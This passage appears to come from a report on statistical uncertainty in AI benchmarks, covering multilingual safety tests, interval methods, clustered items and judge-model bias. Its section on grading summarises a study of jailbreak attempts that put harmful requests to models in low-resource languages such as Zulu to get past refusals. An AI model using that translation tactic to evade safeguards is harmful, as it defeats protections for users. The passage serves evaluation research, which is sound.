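The quality of the translations varies much more than the number of questions. Professional translations or corrections cover 14 languages. Ten of these use a professional translation that OpenAI released for others to use and described in the system card (a report on a model's tests and safety) for its o1 model. Volunteers worked on another 11 languages, each of which needed at least 50 human-translated questions to qualify. The other 16 rely on machine translation. People translated or checked every question in the "Lite" version, which covers 15 languages but has only 400 questions per language.

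The test has equally many questions in each language, but very few about some cultures. Annotators reviewed 2,850 of the English questions, a fifth of the test, and found that 792 required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. About 355 of those required cultural knowledge. Among the questions tagged with a single culture, 86.5% were about Western culture, 1.1% about African cultures and 0.7% about Indigenous ones, which is at most four questions on Africa and two on Indigenous peoples. The results can therefore give a Yoruba speaker a quite precise estimate of how well a model answers questions about the United States in Yoruba, but almost no information about how well it answers questions about Yoruba culture.

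The error bars in the paper's charts show the standard deviation across languages, or how much scores differ from one language to another. On questions that need no cultural knowledge, this deviation averages 6.4 points for languages with few digital resources, about twice the figure for well-resourced languages. The bars would be about as long if each language had a million questions, so they don't show how precisely the benchmark measures any single language.

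### Tests of safety in many languages

MultiJail also gives each language the same number of items, but only 315. That is enough to detect frequent failures, but not to rule out rare ones. A model that responded safely to all 315 prompts in a language could still have a true failure rate of 1.2%.

The joint test was larger, with a full set of 699 prompts per language: 251 on jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), 148 on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes tested two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and native speakers judged whether the responses were acceptable. The average score was 85.1% for one model and 73.7% for the other, and every language scored within about 10 to 15% of English. On 699 prompts, a score of 85% has a margin of error of 2.6 points.

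The smaller categories were still large enough to show some big differences. In Swahili, the two models' results differed by up to 31 points in a category. With 100 prompts per model, the margin of error for such a difference is at most 14 points.

Cantonese has over 85 million native speakers but got far fewer prompts. The Canadian team translated only 148, since machine translation kept confusing Cantonese with Mandarin and needed heavy correction. The team judged the models' safety in Cantonese to be reasonably good, but the prompts covered only privacy, sensitive information and intellectual property, not jailbreaking, where the safeguards were weakest across the other languages. Only 12 prompts dealt with sensitive information, and even 12 acceptable answers would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 24%.

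Vij and colleagues describe their findings as indicative and acknowledge limits, including that each language's results come from a single run, though they ran the English test three times and the Japanese test twice and found the results consistent enough. In July 2025, the institutes followed up with a test of AI agents in English and eight other languages, using two judge models instead of one and collecting more detailed human annotations, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (November 2026) found no later joint exercise.

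LSR, short for Linguistic Safety Robustness, is by far the smallest of these safety tests. In January 2026 Faruna gave one model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 14 harmful prompts in each of five languages and recorded how often it refused. The paper reports approximate rates without intervals. The intervals below are Wilson intervals for the nearest whole number of refusals:

| Language | Reported refusal rate | Nearest count out of 14 | 95% interval |
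|---|---|---|---|
| English | about 90% | 13 | 69% to 99% |
| Yoruba | about 55% | 8 | 33% to 79% |
| Igbo | about 50% | 7 | 27% to 73% |
| Hausa | about 40% | 6 | 21% to 67% |
| Igala | about 35% | 5 | 16% to 61% |

Some of these drops are unlikely to be due to chance, even with 14 prompts. Fisher's exact test on the counts in the table, comparing each language with English, gives p-values of about 0.03 for Igbo, 0.01 for Hausa and 0.004 for Igala, but 0.08 for Yoruba.

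The evidence for the order of the four African languages is much weaker. Faruna argues that refusals weaken as a language gets rarer in the training data, with Yoruba the best represented and Igala, which has about two million speakers, the worst. But Yoruba and Igala differ by only three refusals (p = 0.45). The data are compatible with both Faruna's explanation and the four languages being equally affected.

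There are reasons to doubt that language alone caused the drop. The African-language prompts were not translations of the English ones, so differences in wording may explain part of it. The program that counted refusals also searched for English phrases, and could have missed a refusal written in Hausa. (The paper's summary measure has a slip too. It defines the share of refusals lost as one minus the ratio of the two rates, which would be 0.61 for Igala. The 0.55 it reports is simply 90% minus 35%.)

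LSR is best read as a warning that deserves a larger study. No major multilingual benchmark had included Igala before, so even 14 prompts are an improvement. Faruna thinks a production-grade version would need at least 50 prompts per language. With 50 prompts, a refusal rate of 36% would have an interval from 24% to 50%, which is still wide but clearly below a 90% rate in English.

### Tests that only experts can write

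FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, an average of 13 per category, and some categories have fewer than three. A model that solved both problems in a category of two could have a true success rate as low as 34%.

These categories are branches of mathematics, not groups of people, but they show how small categories can get when items are expensive. More than 60 mathematicians worked on FrontierMath. Bowyer and colleagues also mention CUAD, a test of contract understanding with 510 documents, which cost an estimated $2 million, or nearly $4,000 per document. They expect such specialised tests to become more common because models have largely solved the big, easy ones. If so, a benchmark builder who wants separate results by language or demographic group will have fewer items to divide among the groups.

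### How often papers report uncertainty

The WinoBias, CrowS-Pairs, BBQ and LSR papers give scores for particular groups or categories without confidence intervals, which is typical of the field. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% of them (about 71) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

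The review began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then made the final selection and answered 21 questions about each paper. Two reviewers independently read 46 of the papers, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. So the 16% could be off by a few points, but it seems very unlikely that the true figure is a majority.

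At most 16% of the papers gave an interval for every subgroup. The true share is probably much lower, because a single test on the overall scores was enough for a paper to count toward the 16%. However, the sample ends in 2024, before NIST and the international network of institutes published their advice on error bars. It also covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and developers who use a benchmark later can report their results more carefully.

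Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist. Several would help small groups, although the review isn't specifically about them. One is to measure each component of an ability separately. Another is to choose items by random sampling or by stratified sampling, which divides the pool into groups and samples from each. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks reviewed used random sampling for any of their items, and 12.3% relied entirely on easily available data. Stratified sampling is more useful for small groups because benchmark developers can decide how many items each group gets.

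## Why do the usual error bars come out too narrow for small groups?

The usual error bars are too narrow for small groups for two reasons. The textbook formula relies on a normal approximation, which fails when there are few items or the score is near 0% or 100%. It also treats the items as independent, although many benchmarks build a group's items from a few templates, passages or source prompts. Both problems can affect the same result, so even in the minority of papers that report intervals, a small group's score can look much more certain than it is.

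### Scores near 0% or 100%

The Wald interval is the observed score plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the system's true accuracy and n is the number of items. The true accuracy is unknown, so the formula uses the observed score in its place. If a system gets all 20 items right, the observed score is 1, p(1 − p) is zero, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which would mean the system never makes a mistake. The interval also has zero width when the system gets every item wrong.

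Suppose a system's true accuracy for some group is 95%. On 20 items, it gets a perfect score 36% of the time, and the Wald interval then has zero width at 100%, so it misses the true value. As a result, the nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 64% of the time. A lucky result raises the score and also shortens the error bar.

This matters for the lower-end rule, under which a system passes only if the lower end of its interval reaches 90%. With Wilson intervals, no system can pass on 20 items. With Wald intervals, a system passes whenever it gets every item right. This is easier with fewer items, so the rule makes passing easier when results are more uncertain, though it should make it harder. A system with a true rate of 85% gets 20 out of 20 only 4% of the time, but it gets 5 out of 5 44% of the time.

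The bootstrap, a popular alternative, has the same problem. It draws 20 items at random from the 20 in the test, allowing repeats, calculates the score, and does this thousands of times. The interval covers the middle 95% of those scores. If the model got every item right, every resample also scores 100%, and the interval again has no width. With 19 out of 20 right, the bootstrap interval runs from 85% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 76% to 99%.

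Bowyer and colleagues measured this problem with simulations. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). For each of the 80,000 datasets, they calculated intervals by several methods, at stated levels from 80% to 99.5%, and counted how often the intervals contained the true accuracy. They repeated the whole process five times.

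Even with 100 items, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was lower still with fewer items, and bootstrap intervals also fell well short of 95%.

The 92.5% is an average over all possible accuracies, so it overstates coverage where the method is weakest. For a system with a true accuracy of 98%, the binomial formula gives a coverage of about 87% on 100 items. Safety tests usually have accuracies this high, since most systems respond safely to most prompts.

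The problem also shows up in real tests. Bowyer and colleagues calculated intervals for published results on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-question mathematics competition. Some of the Wald intervals had zero width and others extended past 100%.

### Three better intervals

Bowyer and colleagues discuss three alternatives for items scored right or wrong. In the formulas below, x is the number of right answers out of n, p̂ is the observed score x/n, and z is 1.96.

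The Wilson interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% Wilson interval includes every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, using a standard error calculated from that rate instead of from the observed score. After a perfect score, a possible true rate of 90% still has a standard error above zero, so the interval does not shrink to a single point.

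The Clopper–Pearson interval avoids the normal approximation altogether. Its lower end is the true rate at which x or more right answers would have a probability of only 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which x or fewer would. Software finds both ends with the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. If B(q; a, b) is the point below which a share q of the Beta(a, b) distribution lies, the interval runs from

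B(0.025; x, n − x + 1) to B(0.975; x + 1, n − x)

except that the lower end is 0 when x is 0, and the upper end is 1 when x is n.

The Beta–Bernoulli interval is Bayesian. It starts from the assumption that every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and updates this on the results. The updated distribution is Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1), as if the tester had begun with one right and one wrong answer already on the books. The interval runs from

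B(0.025; x + 1, n − x + 1) to B(0.975; x + 1, n − x + 1)

Strictly, this is a "credible interval" rather than a confidence interval. Given the starting assumption, there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies inside it.

With few items, no method can have exactly 95% coverage for every true rate, because a test of 20 items has only 21 possible scores. For a true rate of 95% and 20 items, the Wilson and Beta–Bernoulli intervals both have about 92% coverage, and the Clopper–Pearson interval has about 98%. Clopper–Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true rate, but its interval is usually wider than necessary. The guarantee may be worth having when a tester is certifying that something dangerous is rare. For routine reporting, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson or the Beta–Bernoulli interval.

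### No unsafe answers in 20 prompts

Small safety tests often find no unsafe answers. The table shows what each method gives in that case, where p is the rate of unsafe answers.

| Method | 0 unsafe out of 20 | 1 unsafe out of 20 | 0 unsafe out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | exactly 0% | −4.6% to 14.6% | exactly 0% |
| Wilson | up to 16.1% | 0.9% to 23.6% | up to 0.19% |
| Clopper–Pearson | up to 16.8% | 0.1% to 24.9% | up to 0.18% |
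| Beta–Bernoulli | up to 16.1% | 1.2% to 23.8% | up to 0.18% |

When a system has no failures, the Wald interval is the same for 20 prompts as for 2,000. The other three methods give nearly the same intervals as one another in either case, so the choice among them matters much less than avoiding the Wald interval. Their intervals also show that 20 safe answers are weak evidence of safety. A system that answered one prompt in ten unsafely would still get through 20 prompts without a failure 12% of the time.

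The rule of three gives nearly the same answer without software. If a test of n items has no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/n. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

For 20 prompts the rule gives 15%, and for 2,000 prompts 0.15%. These figures are slightly lower than those in the table because the rule puts all 5% of the risk on one side, while a two-sided interval puts 2.5% there. (The two-sided version would be a rule of 3.7.)

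The rule can also be used to work out how many prompts a test needs. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes 300 prompts with no failures, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000. Even 0.1% may be too high for a harm as serious as instructions for a weapon, but hardly any language other than English has 3,000 prompts of its own.

### Does another set of simulations agree?

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested more methods than Bowyer and colleagues did, as part of the work on evalstats, a software package for small AI evaluations. The simulations for right-or-wrong items used 12 fixed true rates, from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 datasets for each combination of rate and size. The table gives the coverage of intervals with a stated level of 95%, and its last column gives the lowest coverage for any one combination.

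| Method | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 91.3% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 87.8% | 91.4% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 94.6% | 90.8% |
| Beta–Bernoulli | 96.7% | 94.4% | 95.2% | 94.7% | 81.0% |

Clopper–Pearson's coverage averaged 97.6%, so it was again wider than necessary. The Wald interval does especially badly here because seven of the 12 true rates are at most 10% or at least 90%. Arawjo also drew small samples from the results of large real benchmarks and treated the full result as the truth. On these samples, the Wald interval's coverage was better, at 84.9% for 15 items and 94.9% for 100, and Wilson's was around 96% throughout.

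Both papers recommend the Wilson interval for a single score and warn against the Wald interval and the ordinary bootstrap. Arawjo uses Wilson intervals by default in evalstats, including for 100 items or more.

Bowyer and colleagues and Arawjo differ in how far they trust Bayesian intervals. Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies uniformly between 0% and 100%, exactly as their Bayesian method assumes, so its average coverage has to be right. Arawjo held the true rates fixed, and the coverage of the Beta–Bernoulli interval fell to 81% in the worst case.

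Suppose a system gives unsafe answers 2% of the time and the test has ten prompts. If one answer is unsafe, the Beta–Bernoulli interval starts at 2.3%, just above the true rate. The interval therefore includes the true rate only when no answers are unsafe, which happens 82% of the time. With one unsafe answer, the Wilson interval starts at 1.8% and includes the true rate. Bowyer and colleagues checked what happens when systems are better or worse than the Bayesian method assumes, and found that the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the Wald ones. But for small groups and rare failures, the Wilson interval looks like the safer default.

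The sharper disagreement is about how to compare two systems on the same items, where a hard item tends to lower both scores. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model. Arawjo prefers the Bonett–Price interval, which is a Wald interval calculated after adding two imaginary items, one that only the first system gets right and one that only the second gets right. The same statistics apply to one system tested in two languages, if the items are translations of each other.

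In Arawjo's simulations, the worst coverage was 91.7% for Bonett–Price and 89.0% for the Bayesian method, and Bonett–Price ran about 80 times faster. The Bayesian method detected 24% of the real differences, compared with 20% for Bonett–Price, but it also produced more false positives (2.3% compared with 1.2%, when 5% would be acceptable). For tests with fewer than 100 items, these differences between the methods seem too small to worry about.

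Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 items, even though more data should help. The cause may be computational. The method generates 10,000 random guesses about the two systems and keeps those that fit the results, and fewer guesses fit as the data accumulate. If this is the cause, more guesses or a better algorithm would fix the problem.

Both papers recommend the Wilson interval for independent items scored as right or wrong. For fractional scores or ratings from 1 to 5, Arawjo recommends other intervals. No interval for a single score fixes the second problem, which is that the items may not be independent.

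### Items that resemble each other

A test with 2,000 prompts may contain only 25 distinct ideas, each repeated in 80 variants with the names and places changed. A system that mishandles one of these ideas will probably mishandle many of its variants. The formulas above count every variant as a separate piece of evidence, so the error bars come out too narrow.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this, because they often interview several people in the same household or village. A *cluster* is a set of items with a common source, such as one template or one reading passage. The correlation within clusters, ρ, measures how alike the results in a cluster are. It is 0 if results from the same template are no more alike than results from different ones, and 1 if the system always gets either all of a template's items right or all of them wrong. With m items in each cluster,

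design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

The formula follows from how variances add. If m items are independent, the variance of their total is m times the variance of one item. If the items are correlated, each also varies with the m − 1 others in its cluster, which multiplies the variance of the total by a further 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two items in the cluster. The effective sample size is the number of independent items that would provide as much information as the correlated ones.

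If 1,000 prompts are made from 25 templates, 40 from each, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.3 = 12.7. The 1,000 prompts then give about as much information as 79 independent ones. At a score of 90%, the margin of error is 6.6 points either way, rather than the 1.9 points found by treating all the prompts as independent.

More variants of the same 25 templates would hardly help. Even 10,000 prompts would give an effective sample size of only 83, which is about the maximum possible (25/0.3), so beyond a certain point only new templates add information.

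A weaker correlation still reduces the effective sample size. In an example from *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 leave an effective sample size that is 29% of the nominal one. The paper also warns that putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent items is only an approximation. Modeling the correlation directly is more principled.

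Testers write templates about, say, stereotypes of disabled people to learn how a system treats disabled people in general, including in situations the templates don't cover. The templates are therefore a sample, and the correction is needed. It would be unnecessary for a user who cared only about these 25 templates, since they would then not be a sample of anything, but it would be strange to care only about them.

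Running the same items many times creates the same problem in an extreme form. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives each model 225 short scenarios 30 times, using a setting that makes the repeated answers nearly identical. Treating all 6,750 answers as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small (roughly the square root of 30). The paper therefore averages the runs for each scenario and counts 225 items.

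### How large are the correlations?

Correlations between questions in the same cluster vary widely. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on three benchmarks, with and without a correction for clusters. Dividing the corrected error by the uncorrected one and squaring the result gives the design effect, from which the correlation can be calculated. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of advice on industrial maintenance that generates many questions from each maintenance rule, reports the correlation directly for 30 models.

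| Benchmark | What the items in a cluster share | Items | Items per cluster | Correlation | Effective items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-H (reading, high school level) | a passage | 3,498 | 3 | about 0.1 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (arithmetic in ten languages) | a question, in translation | 2,500 | 10 | about 0.3 | about 700 |
| DROP (reading with calculation) | a passage | 9,622 | 16 | about 0.5 | about 1,000 |
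| DiagnosticIQ | a maintenance rule | about 5,200 | 45 | about 0.9 | about 130 |

(The correlation for DROP is particularly rough, because the formula assumes clusters of equal size. The item count for DiagnosticIQ follows from its reported effective size.)

DiagnosticIQ shows how correcting for clusters can change a conclusion. Three leading models scored within a point of each other, and the correction left no statistically significant difference between them. A test that treated the questions as independent gave a p-value about three times too small.

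Each cluster in MGSM is one question in ten languages, so the correction applies to the average over all languages. The score for a single language, such as Swahili, doesn't need it, because each of the 250 questions appears only once in that language. Scores in different languages rise and fall together because they depend on the same questions, so the difference between two languages is more precise than their separate intervals suggest.

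Templates are the bigger danger for small groups because they make it easy to produce many items about people for whom few items exist.

### What BBQ's items are worth

For example, Parrish and colleagues report 325 templates for BBQ, the test of stereotypes. They wrote 25 for each of its nine categories and two intersectional ones, and another 25 each for race and gender that use proper names. They analyse the templates with proper names separately, so each category result is based on 25 templates.

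Their statement that each template produces between 8 and 200 examples fits less well. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-role Debates as Feedback for Bias Mitigation in LLMs* (2024) lists 15,960 examples for race by gender, or 638 for each of 25 templates. Race by socio-economic status has 446 per template, and socio-economic status alone has 275. Either the upper limit of 200 is wrong or it applies to something narrower, such as one of the three comparisons in an intersectional template. The calculation below depends much more on the number of templates than on the number of examples each one produces.

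Parrish and colleagues don't report a correlation within templates, so the table uses two plausible values. The margins are for a score of 80%.

| BBQ category | Items | Items per template | Margin if independent | Margin if ρ = 0.1 | Margin if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | 864 | 35 | ±2.7 points | ±5.6 points | ±8.9 points |
| Religion | 1,200 | 48 | ±2.3 points | ±5.4 points | ±8.8 points |
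| Race by gender | 15,960 | 638 | ±0.6 points | ±5.0 points | ±8.6 points |

Race by gender has 18 times as many items as sexual orientation, but with a correlation of 0.3 it has only about 6% more effective items (83 against 78). The intersectional categories are therefore probably tested about as well as the smallest category, even though their item counts make them look like the best-tested part of BBQ.

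Even 25 may overstate the number of independent clusters in a category. Parrish and colleagues usually wrote at least two templates for each stereotype, so that a result wouldn't depend on one phrasing. For example, two of the religion templates use the stereotype that Jews are greedy. A system that has learned that stereotype will tend to fail both, so the number of independent clusters is closer to a dozen for a category and smaller still for a single religion.

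*BanglaBBQ* (2026), an adaptation for Bangladesh, expands each template into eight items by combining two contexts, two questions and two answer orders. (An extra version of each template adds four more.) With a correlation of 0.3, eight items from one template provide about as much information as 2.6 independent items, and 638 provide about as much as 3.3. The smaller expansion therefore loses little information and requires running far fewer items.

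### Clustered standard errors

The design effect requires a value for the correlation. Clustered standard errors, which Miller recommends for AI benchmarks, take it from the results instead. If sᵢ is the score on item i and s̄ is the average score, then

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over all pairs of different items in the same cluster

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. If two items from one passage tend to be right or wrong together, their product is positive on average, and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products cancel, leaving the ordinary standard error. Miller describes the result as a sliding scale between counting items and counting clusters.

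Suppose a reading test has four passages with five questions each. A system answers every question correctly on three passages but only one on the fourth, scoring 16 out of 20, or 80%. The ordinary standard error is 8.9 points, but the clustered standard error is 17.3 points because all four mistakes come from one passage.

Resampling can also take clusters into account. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) built a multilingual safety test from 200 harmful English requests. They replaced the harmful phrases in each request with blanks, translated the resulting template and two paraphrases, and filled in the blanks in several ways. Each request could produce up to 15 harmful prompts in each of 60 languages, for a total of up to 180,000.

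The intervals came from a cluster bootstrap, which drew the 200 original requests at random with repeats rather than drawing individual prompts, kept all the prompts derived from each request together, and recalculated the results 2,000 times. One model, Olmo-3.1-32B, gave unsafe answers to 13.7% of the translated prompts, with an interval from 12.2% to 15.2%. With 180,000 independent prompts, the margin would have been 0.2 points instead of 1.5.

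About 2,000 independent prompts would give an interval of that width, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.1 among prompts derived from the same request. Other results in the paper also suggest that the variants are far from copies of each other. On a second set of requests, templates that elicited unsafe answers with only some of their fillings produced at least 60% of every model's unsafe answers.

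Those intervals are for averages over all the languages, but the rate for each language still depends on the same 200 requests. If all the variants of a request got the same result in some language, an unsafe rate of 13.7% there would have a margin of error of nearly 5 points.

Like the ordinary bootstrap, the cluster bootstrap gives an interval of zero width when the sample contains no unsafe answers. Olmo gave none to the 200 original English requests, and Neuwinger and colleagues report an interval from 0.0% to 0.0%. The Wilson interval would reach 1.9%. This makes little difference to the comparison with translated requests, where the figure of 13.7% is still far higher. But someone who read only the English result could conclude that Olmo never gives unsafe answers in English, which a test of 200 requests cannot establish.

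### When there are few clusters

Clustered standard errors account for dependence, but they rely on the number of clusters being large. In the example with four passages, 80% plus or minus 1.96 × 17.3 points gives an interval from 46% to 114%, which again includes impossible values above 100%. If the system had answered every question correctly, the interval would again have had zero width.

The method also has to estimate how much passages differ, and four passages are too few to do this well. It measures each passage against the average of the same four, which makes them look more alike than they are. Economists often compensate by multiplying the squared standard error by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of clusters, and by replacing 1.96 with a larger value from the t distribution. With four clusters, that value is 3.18, and the two corrections together increase the margin in the example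 from 34 points to 64. With 25 clusters of equal size, they widen the interval by only about 7%.

Clusters of very different sizes are harder to handle. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) works through a case with nine clusters of 20 observations and one of 200. The usual variance estimate can then be too low or too high, depending on how the correlations within clusters relate to cluster size, and it is too low if all the clusters have the same correlation. Benchmarks have clusters like these when some templates produce many more items than others. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a practical guide for economists, warns that using these methods properly often takes "a good deal of care".

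Bowyer and colleagues tested clustered standard errors in a second set of simulations, and with small datasets the intervals again contained the truth too rarely. What worked was a hierarchical Bayesian model. It has one overall accuracy, θ, and lets each cluster have its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution centred on θ:

cluster accuracy ~ Beta(dθ, d(1 − θ))

The number d determines how much the clusters vary, and the correlation within clusters is 1/(1 + d). Since d is unknown, the model weights many combinations of θ and d by how well each explains the number of right answers in every cluster. The interval is the range of θ that holds the middle 95% of the weight. When the data contain little information about how much clusters differ, a wide range of d values keeps substantial weight, and the interval widens.

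The hierarchical model was the only method in the comparison with the right coverage at every size tested. But Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the same model, which favored it. Their simulated clusters were also strongly correlated, at about 0.6 on average, so clustered standard errors may do better on benchmarks with weaker correlations. The case for the hierarchical model is strongest when a group has only a few clusters, or when the system makes almost no mistakes.

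Suppose a system gives no unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts made from 25 templates. The Wald interval, the clustered standard error and both kinds of bootstrap all put the failure rate at exactly 0%, with no margin of error. The Wilson interval goes up to 0.4% if the 1,000 prompts are independent. If results from the same template have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 79 and the upper limit is about 4.7%. If a template's prompts always succeed or fail together, the test amounts to 25 prompts, and the upper limit is 13%.

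The results can't be used to tell which of these limits is right, because a test without failures contains no information about whether failures come in clusters. The tester has to get that information elsewhere, such as from the results of weaker systems that failed on the same templates. With Bowyer and colleagues' starting assumptions, the hierarchical model gives an upper limit of about 8%, roughly twenty times the limit for 1,000 independent prompts.

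## What errors do confidence intervals leave out?

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which test items were chosen. It leaves out grading mistakes, items that differ from what the group would ask, and human raters who don't represent the group. Adding items doesn't reduce these errors and only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

Small groups are more exposed to these errors. Their test items are often translated from English, and few people are available to check the grades. The AI models that do much of the grading also tend to work less well in their languages.

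### Two graders, 74 points apart

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to each of three small open models and compared ways of grading the answers. Some jailbreak attempts used languages with little digital text, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The table shows how many of those attempts each grader counted as successful, meaning the model complied instead of refusing.

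| Model tested | Search for refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Judge model with written criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 46 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Vicuna | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| Qwen3 | 48 of 50 | 29 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

For Vicuna, the Wilson interval runs from 67% to 89% with the classifier's grades and from 2% to 16% with the judge model's. If both graders are supposed to measure the same thing, at least one interval is far from the true rate, even though both were calculated correctly.

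Vicuna's answers explain part of the gap. In 31 of the 50 answers selected for the classifier, the model only translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal, but it doesn't help anyone do harm. Since only 19 answers were not translations, at least 21 of the classifier's 40 "successes" were translations.

This doesn't show that a grader misread Zulu, because the experiment translated the answers back into English before grading them. The graders also didn't always see the same answers. Each request produced four answers, one per language. A separate scorer picked one of them for the classifier, while the judge model graded all four and kept the highest score. (That makes its low counts more striking, since it had four chances per request to find a harmful answer.)

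The judge model was more lenient than the classifier on another kind of attempt, counting 56 successes out of 150 where the classifier counted none. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels to show which grader was more accurate.

### How a judge's mistakes distort a comparison

A judge model, meaning an AI model that grades another system's answers, can make two kinds of mistake. It can fail a good answer or pass a bad one. Let s be the share of good answers that it passes, c the share of bad answers that it fails, and θ the true share of good answers. Then

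expected judge score = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng et al., 2026) simulates a judge that marks 90% of correct answers as correct and 70% of incorrect answers as incorrect. If 50% of the answers are truly correct, this judge reports 60% on average, and if 90% are, it reports 84%. The two kinds of mistake cancel only when the true rate is 75%. With 1,000 answers per test, intervals based on the judge's raw scores almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the mistakes nearly cancelled.

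A judge like this also shrinks differences between groups. If the true rates are 90% for a large group and 50% for a small one, the measured rates are 84% and 60%, so a gap of 40 points becomes 24. A judge that is worse in one language than in another can create a gap where none exists. If the true rate is 90% in both languages, but s and c are 0.95 and 0.8 in the first and 0.8 and 0.6 in the second, the measured rates are 87.5% and 76%.

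Judges do seem to be worse in some languages. Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TukaBench*, tested how models respond to harmful requests in seven African languages. For six of the languages, three native speakers each labelled the same 250 responses, from five models, and the majority label served as the reference. The table shows how often three judge models gave the same label:

| Language | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
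|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Hausa | 70% | 76% | 74% |
| Chichewa | 66% | 71% | 68% |
| Yoruba | 61% | 67% | 69% |
| Igbo | 58% | 65% | 67% |
| Amharic | 57% | 63% | 60% |

The two newer judges vary less between languages, but neither does well in Amharic, the only one of the six with a non-Latin script.

One comparison suggests that GPT-4.1, the judge, misses harmful answers, a pattern that agreement rates can't show because they don't separate missed harms from false alarms. Native speakers labelled 34% of GPT-5.2's responses to 50 Hausa prompts harmful. GPT-4.1 labelled no more than 10% of that model's responses harmful on any of the benchmark's three main sets of Hausa prompts. The 50 prompts may have been harder than average, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

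### Why high agreement isn't enough

Researchers often check a judge model against a small set of human grades. If the two mostly agree, they use the judge's grades as if people had given them. Arawjo found that this can produce false findings even when agreement is very high.

In those simulations there was no true difference between the conditions, so a test at the 5% level should have given a false positive 5% of the time. With right-or-wrong grades, the false positive rate could still be about 37% at a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance, and researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 "almost perfect". For ratings from 1 to 5, the false positive rate was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, and returned to its expected level only above 0.99.

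A judge with high agreement can still create a false difference between groups, because agreement depends on how many mistakes the judge makes, not on whether they favour one group. If the judge is otherwise consistent, it also adds little noise, so even a small bias can be statistically significant.

Arawjo also gives an example with real data, 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained raters had scored every essay, and their scores did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The average scores from six judge models did differ significantly (p = 0.0002), although the judges' kappa with the human scores was a respectable 0.66 on a random sample of 30 essays per topic. The judges had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on the five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06. If the topics had been languages, their scores would have shown a false disparity between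 languages.

### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* uses a small sample of human grades to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. For an average score, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give a formula that amounts to

corrected score = average judge grade on all N answers + average of (human grade − judge grade) on the n labelled answers

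The standard error combines the uncertainty in both averages:

standard error² ≈ variance of the judge grades / N + variance of (human grade − judge grade) / n

Suppose a judge model rates 95% of 1,000 answers in some language as safe. The usual margin of error is 1.4 points. Native speakers then label a random 40 of the 1,000 answers. The judge rated 38 of the 40 safe, but the speakers rate only 32 safe, and all six disagreements are answers the judge wrongly passed.

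The average difference is −6/40, or −15 points, so the corrected score is 80%. The differences (six of −1 and 34 of 0) have a variance of 0.1275, which gives a standard error of 5.7 points and a margin of about 11. The corrected interval runs from 69% to 91%. The original interval, 93.6% to 96.4%, was about eight times too narrow and lay entirely above the corrected one.

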